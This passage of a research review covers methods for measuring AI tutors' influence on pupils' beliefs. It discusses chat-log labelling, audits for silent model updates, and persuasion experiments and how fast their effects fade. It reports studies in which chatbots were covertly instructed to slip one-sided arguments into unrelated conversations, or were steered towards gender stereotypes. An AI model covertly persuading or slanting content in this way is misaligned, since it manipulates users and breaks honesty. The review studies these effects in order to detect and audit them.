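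A change of model could even hide an effect on beliefs completely. Suppose the tutor in the invented trial overemphasises the alliances in the third year, and then the company installs a new model that overemphasises the decisions in Berlin and Vienna. The two models could push pupils' beliefs in opposite directions, so that by the end of the fourth year pupils believe what they would have believed without the tutor. Researchers could add a measurement just before the change if the company warned them in time.

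The new default also makes exposure harder to define. Exposure is how much of the relevant content a student met in conversations with the tutor. When a tutor opens by itself, a student may read its first message and never reply. Researchers should therefore record what appeared on the screen and for how long, as well as what the student typed.

### From chat logs to a count for each pupil

To measure exposure, researchers need to record both sides of every conversation, with the time and a code for the student. Each student needs a separate login, because shared devices prevented Google from linking messages to individual students in Sierra Leone. Researchers should also save the model's name, the company's instructions to it and any settings each time one of these changes.

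Recording the model's name isn't enough, because a company can change a model without renaming it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers sent hourly requests to 189 services that give software access to language models and found 37 suspected unannounced changes in a little over four months. Two of the providers they contacted said they couldn't share details. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that customers may therefore be using a different model from the one described in the company's documents.

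Researchers then have to define the content they are looking for. For example, "explains why the war began, names the alliance system, and doesn't mention decisions made in Berlin or Vienna" is a better definition than "biased about the war", which is too vague. They should apply the definition to whole conversations instead of single messages, because a tutor may discuss the alliances in one message and Vienna in the next.

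Two people should label the same sample of conversations without consulting each other. Suppose they label 200, each marks 40 as one-sided, and they agree on 176, or 88%. That sounds high, but two people who each marked a random 20% would agree 68% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.88 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32 = 0.63, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If kappa is low, the definition probably needs more work. People may find it harder to label what an AI writes than what its users write. In *How K-12 Educators Use AI* (2025), two trained coders reached a kappa of 0.59 for teachers' requests to an AI but only 0.30 for its replies.

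Nobody can read every conversation that 4,000 pupils have in four years, so researchers will need a language model to label most of them. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, recommend deciding in advance how closely the model must agree with human labels, and testing it on human-labelled texts that nobody used to write its instructions. Otherwise, researchers may keep adjusting the instructions until they work well only on the texts used to develop them.

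Language models can label some kinds of message well. *A bottom-up taxonomy of student discourse with a Socratic AI physics tutor* (2026) reports that an expert and a language model agreed with a kappa of 0.78 when labelling 287 messages from students to a physics tutor. In *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026), researchers refined a model's instructions against 1,500 human-labelled queries before using it to label a set of 142,526.

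Agreement among several AI models can make researchers much too confident in the models' labels. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, asked three models from different companies to explain why students had made 100 errors in mathematics tutoring sessions. The models agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.76 to 0.78, but with the final human labels at only 0.52 to 0.60. They all tended to diagnose a gap in understanding when the student had merely slipped, or when the transcript was too unclear to tell. The human labels were imperfect too, since the two raters had agreed at only 0.59 before discussing their differences.

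Checking only the conversations that the model has flagged doesn't show how many it missed. Suppose it flags 1,000 of 10,000 conversations about the war as one-sided, and a person who reads a sample of those 1,000 finds that 90% of the flags are right. If 10% of the other 9,000 conversations are also one-sided, the model missed 900, as many as it correctly flagged.

Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, found a similar problem in 35,618 job advertisements that a language model had labelled as remote or not. The model rarely flagged an on-site job as remote, but it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those tended to be better paid. As a result, the estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs was nearly 40% too small. More advertisements would not have helped, because the model would have made the same mistakes on them. In a tutor's logs, a model might catch a one-sided summary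 but miss a slant spread over a long conversation. If pupils who love history have the longest conversations, the model would miss more of the slant in their logs, and its errors would be related to the beliefs under study.

Researchers therefore need to read some unflagged conversations too. If they read a random 300 of the 9,000 and find 30 that are one-sided, each of those represents 30 conversations, so the estimate is 900 missed conversations (roughly 600 to 1,200, allowing for chance). *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes more efficient corrections based on the same idea, which require researchers to know each text's chance of being chosen for human labelling. The people reading the conversations shouldn't know the pupils' belief scores, since that could influence their judgement.

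The final step is to count the one-sided conversations that each pupil had. Of the 4,000 pupils with the tutor, perhaps 1,400 had none, 2,000 had between one and three, and 600 had more. If the trial then found no effect on beliefs, researchers could say that 65% of pupils had seen the slanted account at least once and that the average belief had not changed. If 3,800 pupils had none, researchers could say only that the trial had not tested the tutor on this question.

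Researchers should combine the counts with the random assignment to estimate a complier effect, because comparing the 600 with the 1,400 would have the same flaw as the Goblins study. The counts also leave out what pupils hear elsewhere, so researchers should ask pupils about other AI use and collect the teaching materials, which may emphasise the alliances too.

### Asking the tutor the same questions every month

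Logs alone can't show whether the tutor has changed, because pupils' questions change as well. If the tutor gives more direct answers in May than in April, it may have a new model, or pupils may be pressing it harder before an exam. Researchers can tell these causes apart by asking the tutor the same set of questions every month.

For the invented trial, a monthly audit could have three parts, each with 20 items:

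- **Slant:** questions about contested topics in the syllabus, scored for which explanations the reply includes.
- **Praise:** essays of known quality, half of them weak, scored for how much the tutor praises each.
- **Readiness to give answers:** scripted conversations in which a stuck pupil asks for the solution three times, scored for whether and when the tutor gives it.

Because a language model can reply differently to the same question, researchers should repeat each item about ten times. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared versions of ChatGPT's models, also measured how often the same version gave different answers when a question was repeated. The answers differed in 2.8% of repeats in one comparison and 7.0% in another. A difference between months is evidence that the tutor has changed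 only if it exceeds this variation.

With 20 scripts and ten repeats, the audit produces 200 conversations a month about giving answers. If the tutor gives the answer in 20% of them, the 95% margin of error for the change from one month to the next is at most about 8 percentage points, so a rise to 30% would stand out but a rise to 24% would not. Over four years, making 47 month-to-month comparisons for each of three scores would produce about seven false alarms (3 × 47 × 0.05), so researchers should repeat the audit within a few days of any apparent change.

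Real models have changed by much more than this. The paper on disposition drift describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. Newer models don't steadily improve, either. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores models on how consistently they treat opposing political positions. GPT-5 scored 65%, GPT-5.1 52%, GPT-5.2 43% and GPT-5.5 57%.

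Researchers have to audit the tutor through the same website or app that pupils use. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports a test of how strongly Grok 4 endorsed an ethnonationalist pseudo-scientific claim. On the website, its scores ranged from 10 to 92 in October 2025, with an average of 33. Two weeks later, they were all between 70 and 75. Researchers who tested Grok only through its API would have missed this change, because the average there was about 25 both times.

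Test accounts should also represent different kinds of pupil. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), Grok 4.3 adapted its answers on abortion to users who presented themselves as conservative, but not to those who presented themselves as liberal. An audit with only one kind of user could miss this difference. To test a history tutor, researchers might vary whether the pupil mentions a parent's opinion about the war.

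Sometimes an audit detects a change but not its cause. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) describes repeated questions to several models. A sudden shift in GPT-4o's answers in early October matched a known update, but the researchers found no clear reason for another shift on 24 September. In a school trial, researchers can still use the date of an unexplained shift to check whether pupils' answers changed afterwards.

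Researchers should save every reply, since they may not be able to question an old model again. In *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), only one of four audited models was still available under the same name when the researchers returned. Saving replies also lets the same person or program score old and new ones together, in random order. Otherwise, a change in the scoring could look like a change in the tutor. The company shouldn't see the questions, because it could adjust the tutor to do well on them.

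### From what a tutor writes to what students think

SafeTutors, the benchmark by Hazra and colleagues, shows why an audit needs whole conversations. One of its categories covers harm to the relationship between student and tutor, such as excessive trust or dependence. On average, 17.7% of replies to single questions showed this kind of harm, compared with 77.8% of longer conversations. The student in the longer conversations also pressed the tutor harder with each message, so the increase can't be attributed to length alone. Factual problems, such as misleading explanations, fell from about 61% to 12% in the longer conversations for the ten models with public weights.

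Three AI models judged the replies by majority vote. Two doctoral students also labelled a sample, which is an important check because AI judges can share the same mistakes. No real students took part, so the benchmark can identify which tutors give way under pressure, but not how this affects anyone's beliefs or habits.

In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) combined an audit with an experiment on people. They wrote two sets of instructions for a language model, one neutral and one that steered it towards gender stereotypes. For the audit, the model wrote 1,600 career plans for imaginary graduates whose biographies differed only in name and pronouns. With the biased instructions, the share of sentences describing independence, goals or achievement was 34 percentage points higher for men than for women, compared with a gap of 2 points with the neutral instructions.

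They then randomly assigned 123 undergraduates to write a similar plan with the biased assistant, the neutral assistant or no AI. The gap in the students' own essays was 24 points with the biased assistant, 3 with the neutral one and 12 without AI. Students using the biased assistant recommended a job that matched the gender stereotype in 71% of essays, compared with 39% with the neutral assistant and 45% without AI. None of these students reported noticing anything unusual about the assistant's suggestions, so a trial that relied on asking students whether their tutor was biased would probably have missed it.

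This is good evidence that an assistant's bias can pass into text that students write with its help. It isn't evidence that the students' beliefs changed, because they could have copied suggestions without being persuaded, and nobody asked them to write another essay later without AI. The researchers also required students with an assistant to prompt it at least three times, whereas pupils in an ordinary school might ignore it, as many did with Khanmigo.

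The audit also helps to interpret null results, because a trial of a tutor that isn't slanted can't show whether a slanted one would change students' beliefs. Wambsganss and colleagues had earlier found that an AI writing assistant did not make students' texts more gender-biased, but Hossain and colleagues point out that the assistant had no measurable bias to pass on.

### Privacy

Pupils tell tutors things unrelated to the lesson, including details about their health, families and friends. Replacing names with codes doesn't remove these details, and a classmate could often recognise the writer from them. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act generally requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13. Schools can sometimes consent for parents when the purpose is purely educational, but research may go beyond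 that. The consent requirement affects the invented trial, whose pupils are 12 at the start. In the European Union, the GDPR requires researchers to collect no more personal data than they need for their purpose.

Oreopoulos and Low worked under a data-sharing agreement with approval from a university ethics board, and they paraphrased the student messages they published. A four-year trial can protect privacy further by keeping the conversations on a secure server and running the labelling model there, so that analysts receive only a code and a set of counts for each pupil. If the server belongs to the researchers, no outside company receives the conversations and nobody can update the model without the researchers' knowledge. A few approved people would still have to read samples for human labelling, after software had removed names and addresses.

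Deleting the conversations early protects pupils but prevents researchers from using them to answer new questions. If someone suspects in the fourth year that the tutor was slanted about evolution, researchers can't check that from counts of conversations about the war. One compromise is to delete most conversations after a year and keep a small random sample until the trial ends. Researchers can keep the monthly audits indefinitely because the audits contain no pupil's words.

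Some families will refuse to share conversations, and their children should still be able to use the tutor and take the tests. Researchers can then include these children when estimating the intention-to-treat effect, although their exposure is unknown. Researchers also need to tell pupils that someone may read what they write, which may make pupils more guarded. They need to agree with each school on what happens if a reader finds that a child is in danger.

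## What persuasion experiments show about lasting influence

Whether an AI tutor has a lasting influence on a pupil's beliefs depends on how persuasive its conversations are and how fast their effect fades. If a pupil read the tutor's one-sided account of the First World War three times in the third year, for example, both factors would affect whether the pupil still gave the alliances too much weight a year later. Nobody seems to have measured either persuasiveness or fading in pupils over several years. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which an AI tries to change adults' political or moral views, usually in one conversation.

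### The standard experiment

In persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to rate how much they agree with a statement, such as one supporting a proposed policy, from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each person either to an AI told to argue for the statement or to a comparison group, which talks to an AI about something neutral or has no conversation. Everyone then rates the statement again, and in a few studies they rate it a third time weeks or months later. If the average rating rises from 50 to 62 in the persuasion group and from 50 to 51 in the comparison group, the effect is 11 points.

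That figure is the effect on people who had a persuasive conversation with the AI. The researchers chose the topic, told the AI to persuade participants, and paid them to reply. In ordinary use, most people may never discuss the topic. If only 5% of users have such a conversation, an 11-point effect on them averages about half a point across all users.

The largest set of these experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that a conversation with GPT-4o, typically about nine minutes long, was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Telling the AI to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for an AI told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to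 a person's moral values did worse than that basic instruction. Giving the AI information about the person added less than half a point on average.

These results matter for tutoring because a tutor's job is to supply facts. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

### After one month and after ten

In the same 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o. Between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

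A later project provides a much longer follow-up. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders, who ranged from ordinary members of the public to professional fundraisers and world-champion debaters. All of them argued by text about ten British policies, and the AI models won against every group. Five to ten months later (the median was ten), 2,782 of the people they had tried to persuade rated the policies again:

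| Persuader | Effect straight afterwards | Effect at follow-up | 95% confidence interval at follow-up | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 | 14% |
| Human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 | 5% |

At follow-up, the AI models' effect was still 1.5 points larger than the human effect. The data are too imprecise to conclude that AI persuasion lasts longer than human persuasion, because the true human effect at follow-up could have been as high as 1.9 points, or 26% of the original.

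Effects on behaviour may fade completely. In a separate experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than the comparison group. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect an effect.

The one-month and ten-month figures can't both come from an effect that loses the same fraction every month. If 42% remained after one month, 18% would remain after two (0.42 × 0.42) and less than 0.02% after ten. An effect of 12.9 points would fall to about 0.002 points after ten months, but the ten-month figure was 1.9 points. For 14% to remain after ten months at a constant rate, 82% would have to remain after one. Even if the ten-month effect were 0.4 points, the bottom of the confidence interval, about 71% would have to remain after one month.

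If both figures are right, most of the effect disappears within weeks and the rest fades slowly. For example, a fall from 40% after one month to 14% after ten means losing about 11% of the remaining effect each month. Extrapolating from the first month would wrongly suggest that nothing is left after a year.

But the two figures come from different experiments, so time may not explain all of the mismatch. The one-month figure is for GPT-4o alone, while the later one pools several models, most of them newer, all using the fact-heavy strategy. The later project also used policies the debaters picked because they expected to argue them well. Its researchers did not preregister the follow-up, and about a third of the people did not answer it. A better test would question the same people several times after the same conversation.

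In a preliminary test reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and paid people to discuss social media with it. The chatbot argued to a randomly chosen half that social media is good for mental health, and gave the other half a balanced account. The one-sided version moved answers to five questions by 0.17 SD. The effect was 0.10 SD after three weeks, between 0.06 and 0.08 SD after five to eight weeks, and 0.03 SD after nine weeks, when it was no longer statistically significant.

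Even these nine weeks of data fit both a steady loss of persuasion and a fast loss followed by a slow one. A steady loss of 17% a week would leave an effect of 0.07 SD after five weeks, 0.04 after eight and 0.03 after nine, but every estimate has a margin of error of about 0.08 SD either way. Researchers would need many more participants or a much longer follow-up to tell the two patterns apart.

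People who had heard the one-sided case agreed less that scientists consider social media harmful, and that difference was still about 0.1 SD after eight weeks. Their views on banning social media for under-16s hardly changed, even at the start. Perhaps beliefs about what experts think change more easily, and for longer, than opinions about what the government should do. This is one pattern in an analysis of separate questions that the researchers had not registered in advance, but it is relevant to tutors because a history tutor, for example, constantly gives pupils an impression of what historians think.

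### An effect that seemed to grow

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict all of this. It reports that an AI's influence on moral judgements was stronger two weeks after the conversation than on the same day.

In one experiment, 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong rated eight situations from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one situation, a manager promotes a relative who is bad at her job. After rating each situation, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated it again. The chatbot secretly tried to change their ratings of four situations and, for the other four, chatted about something harmless, such as whether cats are better than dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight situations again.

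Teng and colleagues measured persuasion as the change in the chatbot's intended direction divided by the first rating, so someone who moved from 8 to 7, as intended, scored 0.125. The average score on the same day was 0.087 with persuasion and −0.020 without it. Two weeks later, it was 0.158 with persuasion and 0.030 without it. The gap grew only from 0.107 to 0.128, and the ratings themselves did not differ significantly between the two occasions.

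The claim that the effect grew is based on Cohen's d, the effect in standard deviations, which the paper gives as 0.181 on the day and 0.413 two weeks later. Those values don't match the other published results. When a study compares the same people under different conditions, d is usually the test statistic t divided by the square root of the number of people. That gives 0.49 on the day (3.514 ÷ √51) and 0.31 two weeks later (2.081 ÷ √45), so the effect shrank relative to the variation between people.

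The sample is also small enough that a few people could change the result. Teng and colleagues removed two participants with extreme scores, which left 45 at the follow-up, and the p-value was 0.043. It is hard to put much weight on a value so close to 0.05 without knowing the result with those two included.

A more serious problem is that the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, telling people who gave high ratings to be more lenient and people who gave low ratings to be stricter. Extreme ratings tend to become less extreme when people repeat them, even if nobody tries to persuade them (regression to the mean). With the persuasive chatbot, every such drift counted as persuasion, whereas drifts up and down cancelled out in the comparison.

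Teng and colleagues checked for this by separating the comparison situations into those with high and low first ratings. On the day of the conversation, only ratings of the situations the chatbot had argued about changed, which is fairly good evidence of a short-term effect. Over the next two weeks, high comparison ratings fell as well, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed the same. The gap between them therefore narrowed, and part of the apparent lasting effect would have happened without any persuasion, although the researchers take the result as evidence that persuasion lasted. An effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer had disappeared by then.

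*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) provides better evidence that an effect can last two weeks, and it measured something closer to a reasoning habit. In its analysis of 400 people, a reflective conversation led by an AI raised intellectual humility, the tendency to recognise that one's own beliefs may be wrong. The effect was 0.187 points (about 0.41 SD) both immediately afterwards and 14 days later. The confidence interval for the change between the two measurements includes a loss of about half the effect, so the result rules out rapid disappearance but not the kind of fading that Velez and colleagues observed.

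### Eight weeks of covert argument

All the experiments so far ensured that a persuasive conversation took place. In their main experiment, Velez and colleagues instead tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and it looks for chances to persuade them.

They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and gave them a chatbot that resembled ChatGPT, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode. For four weeks, people got used to it through paid tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for the next eight weeks:

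- For 1,422 people, the chatbot secretly argued against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions.
- For 1,106 people, the chatbot had no such instruction.
- For 632 people, the chatbot had no such instruction either, but at the end they had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and many everyday topics lead to it. Their covert instruction to the chatbot was to wait until a conversation touched on jobs, taxes, poverty or a similar topic, and then to add one or two sentences arguing for its side, at most once per conversation.

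Even so, basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics news story and some suggested questions to everybody's home page. By the end, 60% had seen a mention, but the chatbot had raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations. Some of those mentions contained little argument, and only 44% of the group had a conversation in which the chatbot clearly argued its assigned side.

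| | Covert argument over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Typical amount of text about basic income | 54 words in each conversation that raised it | 212 words |
| When people gave their final views | End of the eight weeks | Straight after the conversation |
| Effect on attitudes to basic income | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Effect on support for paying adults $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
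| Effect on rating the chatbot as trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |

Eight weeks of covert hints had a barely statistically significant effect, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.069 SD. The effect of one open conversation was roughly ten times as large.

Low exposure explains only part of that difference. Being in the covert group made people 51 percentage points more likely to hear the chatbot argue its assigned side. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives a complier effect of about 0.07 SD (Velez and colleagues report 0.068). So if everyone had heard the argument, the effect would have about doubled, but it would still have been only a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

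The rest of the difference probably has two causes. A couple of sentences in a conversation about something else make a much weaker argument than a whole conversation. People also gave their views minutes after the open conversation, whereas someone in the covert group might have read the argument weeks earlier. If 40% of the open conversation's effect lasted a month, it would be 0.14 SD, about twice the covert complier effect instead of five times.

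Some of the data fit this explanation. The covert effect was 0.10 SD among people whose conversations had given the chatbot an opportunity for covert persuasion in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.06 SD among those whose conversations had done so in the seven days before it. Velez and colleagues warn against treating these differences as causal, because the groups depend on how people chose to use the chatbot.

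Repeated exposure did not seem to increase the effect. In seven weekly surveys, the estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, none was statistically significant, and they did not rise over time. To compare people with more and less exposure, the researchers replayed conversations from the first four weeks, before the covert instruction existed, with the instruction added to see how often the chatbot would have raised basic income. This predicted exposure from behaviour that the persuasion could not have influenced. The third of people with the highest predicted exposure went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but the covert instruction had no larger effect on the highest third.

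This is a weak test of the effects of years of exposure, because even the most exposed third averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations. The method would still be useful in a school trial if pupils in every school first used the same neutral tutor for a few weeks. Otherwise, the comparison schools would have no conversations to replay.

People noticed the covert persuasion slightly. They rated the persuasive chatbot as more biased than other participants rated the ordinary one (by 0.12 SD) and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11 SD each), but they trusted it about as much and used it as often. Velez and colleagues argue that this limits how far a company could take covert persuasion, because its customers would leave.

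The researchers had planned to question everyone again four weeks later, but cancelled the survey because the initial effect was so small. The experiment therefore can't show how long the effects of either kind of persuasion about basic income last.

### From adult voters to pupils

Velez and colleagues conclude that single-conversation experiments overstate the political risk from chatbots, because a chatbot can't force its users to discuss politics. But a school can require pupils to discuss history with an AI tutor, and in a lesson on the causes of the First World War, the tutor's account may fill the whole conversation.

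In the invented trial of 80 schools, 65% of pupils with the tutor read a one-sided account of the war at least once, which is close to the 60% of adults who saw basic income mentioned. If that account affected pupils as little as the covert argument affected adults, the average effect across all pupils with the tutor would be 0.04 SD (0.65 × 0.068). If it affected them as much as the open conversation affected adults, the average would be 0.23 SD (0.65 × 0.36). If the SD of pupils' answers were 20 points, these effects would be about 1 point and 5 points out of 100. The trial's threshold for a change that matters is 5 points. If only 14% of the larger effect remained ten months later, it would be less than 1 point.

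The Sierra Leone and Tennessee trials both tested tutors in mathematics lessons, where there is much less to persuade pupils about than in a subject like history. A mathematics tutor could still affect how pupils check their answers or when they give up, but experiments on political persuasion provide almost no evidence about that.

Most tutors also have no instruction to persuade, which is the best reason to expect smaller effects. Language models do lean politically, and Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested whether this lean changes users' views. They had 1,523 Americans discuss policies on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, for three minutes each, with models whose positions on those topics they had already measured. They told some models to argue for a side and others only to stay on topic. The models told to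 argue moved people's positions 10.6 percentage points further than the others did. The others had no detectable effect (−0.2 points), and the result was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided would matter.

That is good evidence about three-minute conversations on subjects where most adults have already taken sides. It is less reassuring about a 13-year-old who reads a clear explanation of why the alliance system caused the war and, having never thought about the subject, has no earlier opinion to defend. Aldahoul and colleagues also studied models that were free to mention both sides, whereas a tutor may leave one out because of its syllabus or instructions.

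A tutor's teaching style should also affect how much it changes students' beliefs. In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues counted about 37 checkable claims in a typical AI conversation. When they limited the AI to human writing speed and length, it made about 12 claims, and its advantage over the best debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. A tutor that explains at length is therefore more likely to shift beliefs than one that mostly asks short questions, whether or not its explanations are accurate. Nobody has tested this with real tutors, but researchers could by randomly assigning students to the two styles.

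Pupils may be easier to persuade because their school chose the tutor and their teachers use it. Experimental evidence from adults suggests that trust matters. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT argued with 2,144 Americans who held a mistaken belief about economics, such as that trade deficits make a country poorer. Among those who got no warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among those first warned that ChatGPT was biased against their political party, it fell by 0.86 points, 28% less. The warned group also wrote more and argued back more. A school's endorsement might, conversely, increase persuasion, but the experiment didn't test endorsements.

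Pupils can't easily stop using a tutor that seems biased, so the loss of customers that Velez and colleagues describe is a weaker safeguard in schools. A teacher or parent would have to notice the problem and complain.

None of these AI experiments included children, so they didn't test the seemingly obvious idea that children are easier to persuade than adults. In the London study with cartoon aliens, adolescents were better than younger children at ignoring wrong advice, but the advice didn't concern anything they cared about.

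A pupil may talk to the same tutor for hundreds of hours, and nobody knows whether the effects of many conversations add up. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research in the 2026 project. *Talk2AI* (2026) describes a dataset in which people discussed one topic, such as climate change or anxiety about mathematics, with the same language model over four weeks. Researchers could use it to follow how views change from one conversation to the next, though four weeks is a small part of a pupil's schooling.

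People become more attached to an AI over several days. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked people to discuss personal relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. Over five days, the 992 participants in the analysis felt closer to the chatbot, considered it more competent and became more willing to follow its advice. The researchers also randomly varied whether the chatbot could use earlier conversations, a questionnaire about the person, or neither. This made no difference to how quickly people grew close to it, and after the first day people were less willing to take advice from the two personalised versions. A tutor that remembers its pupils may therefore gain less influence from doing so than one might expect.

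The increases are hard to interpret because every group used a chatbot and the analysis left out anyone who quit. But after five days, people whose chatbot had the questionnaire answers were more comfortable asking a human expert for advice than people whose chatbot knew nothing about them. Akbulut and colleagues report that comfort with asking other people fell in the group whose chatbot knew nothing about them and in the group whose chatbot remembered conversations. So a chatbot's design can affect whom adults are willing to consult, at least for a few days. These results don't show whether an AI tutor makes pupils less likely to ask a teacher, but researchers could add that to the questions about trusted sources.

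For beliefs, the most useful change to the invented trial would be to add a short test of pupils' views on the First World War in the week after the topic ends, between the existing tests just before the topic and at the end of the fourth year. Both groups of schools would take it. Without it, if the tutor moved pupils' beliefs by 5 points and most of that faded within weeks, the results would look the same as if the tutor had never persuaded anyone. Researchers could give the extra test to a randomly chosen half of the schools in each group, in case answering the questions once more affects what pupils remember a year later.

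## School programmes whose effects on beliefs and reasoning were followed up

Several large trials of teaching without AI tested pupils months or a year after the lessons ended, and still found changes in how pupils judged claims. By contrast, most of the effect of a conversation with a persuasive AI on adults seems to fade within weeks. Such a conversation takes minutes, while school lessons go on for longer and pupils meet the same ideas again in homework and discussion. Researchers could use most of these trials' methods to study an AI tutor, but they should expect smaller effects because the school programmes deliberately taught what the tests measured.

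### Health claims in East African schools

The Informed Health Choices project teaches people to judge claims about medical treatments and other ways of staying healthy. In 2016, researchers from the project randomly assigned 120 primary schools in central Uganda to receive its lessons or carry on as usual. Children aged 10 to 12 had one 80-minute lesson a week for nine weeks, with a textbook built around a comic-book story. In *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention*, Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues report how both groups did in a test at the end of the term and a year later.

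The lessons covered 12 ideas, including that one person's experience is a poor basis for a claim and that a fair comparison needs similar groups of people. The test had two multiple-choice questions on each idea. In an invented example, a man's cough goes away after he drinks herbal tea, and the child has to say whether this shows that the tea works. The pass mark was 13 out of 24, and a child who guessed every answer would get about 9 right on average.

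In 2022, the project ran similar trials with teenagers in 80 schools in Uganda, 80 in Kenya and 84 in Rwanda. Teachers gave ten 40-minute lessons on nine ideas. The test had 18 questions with three options each, and a panel of independent judges set the pass mark at 9, which about 11% of students would reach by guessing. Ssenyonga, Oxman and colleagues (2025) report the Uganda results in *One-year follow-up effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention*, and Chesire, Kaseje and colleagues (2025) report the Kenya results in *Effects of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention*. In *What is the effect of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention*, Mugisha, Nyirazinyoye and colleagues (2025) found that 50.5% of students in Rwanda who had the lessons passed a year later, compared with 19.5% of those who had not. Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues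 (2024) pooled the three trials in *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year*.

| Trial | Passed at end of term: lessons, comparison | Passed a year later: lessons, comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Uganda, primary | 69.0%, 26.8% | 80.1%, 51.5% |
| Uganda, secondary | 55.1%, 24.7% | 53.4%, 33.1% |
| Kenya, secondary | 61.7%, 34.1% | 53.2%, 32.2% |
| Three secondary trials pooled | 58.1%, 25.7% | 52.6%, 28.7% |

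How much of the effect lasted depends on how it is calculated. In the secondary schools that had the lessons, the pass rate fell from 58.1% to 52.6%, which Chesire and colleagues describe as 88% retention after allowing for guessing. But the pass rate in the comparison schools rose over the same year. The adjusted difference between the groups fell from 33.3 to 25.6 percentage points, so about 77% of the effect remained. For average scores, the difference fell from 17.5 to 12.3 points, so 70% remained.

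The primary trial shows even more clearly why a follow-up needs a comparison group, because without one the effect of the lessons would have seemed to grow. Children who had taken the lessons did better a year later than at the end of term, but the comparison schools improved more, and the gap in average scores shrank from 20.0 to 16.7 points. Nsangi and colleagues considered several explanations, including practice from the first test and ordinary development, and found none of them likely.

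A gap of 16.7 points is still about one standard deviation, a very large effect for nine lessons. The pass rates are harder to interpret, because Nsangi and colleagues report an adjusted difference of 39.5 points, although the two percentages in the table differ by only 28.6. They calculated the adjusted difference by converting an odds ratio from their statistical model, and the conversion implies that about 41% of the comparison children would have passed, when 51.5% did.

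The primary-school result also depends on which children took the second test. In the schools with the lessons, 62% of enrolled children took it, compared with 45% in the other schools. When the researchers removed the highest scorers from the lesson schools until the two shares were equal, the gap fell to 6.4 points. This calculation is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that the missing children would have done very well. In the secondary-school trials, 27% of students dropped out overall, with similar shares in both groups.

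### From test answers to everyday decisions

Children who can spot a bad claim in a test may not do so at home. In the primary trial, 54% of children who had the lessons reported thinking about the basis of the last treatment claim they had heard, compared with 49% of those without them. The adjusted difference of 4.1 points was not statistically significant. The lessons also affected whether children said they would find out if a claim was based on research. At the end of term, the share who said so was 10.8 points higher among children who had the lessons, but a year later the difference was only 2.6 points. In the secondary trials, this difference fell only slightly, from 10.7 to 10.1 points.

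Chesire and colleagues chose ten students at random from each secondary school and asked them to write down a health claim they had come across in the past week. The students then explained what the claim was based on, how reliable it was and whether they would act on it. This is a better method than asking about intentions. Among students who correctly identified the claim and its basis, 62% of those who had the lessons judged its reliability correctly, compared with 42% of those who did not.

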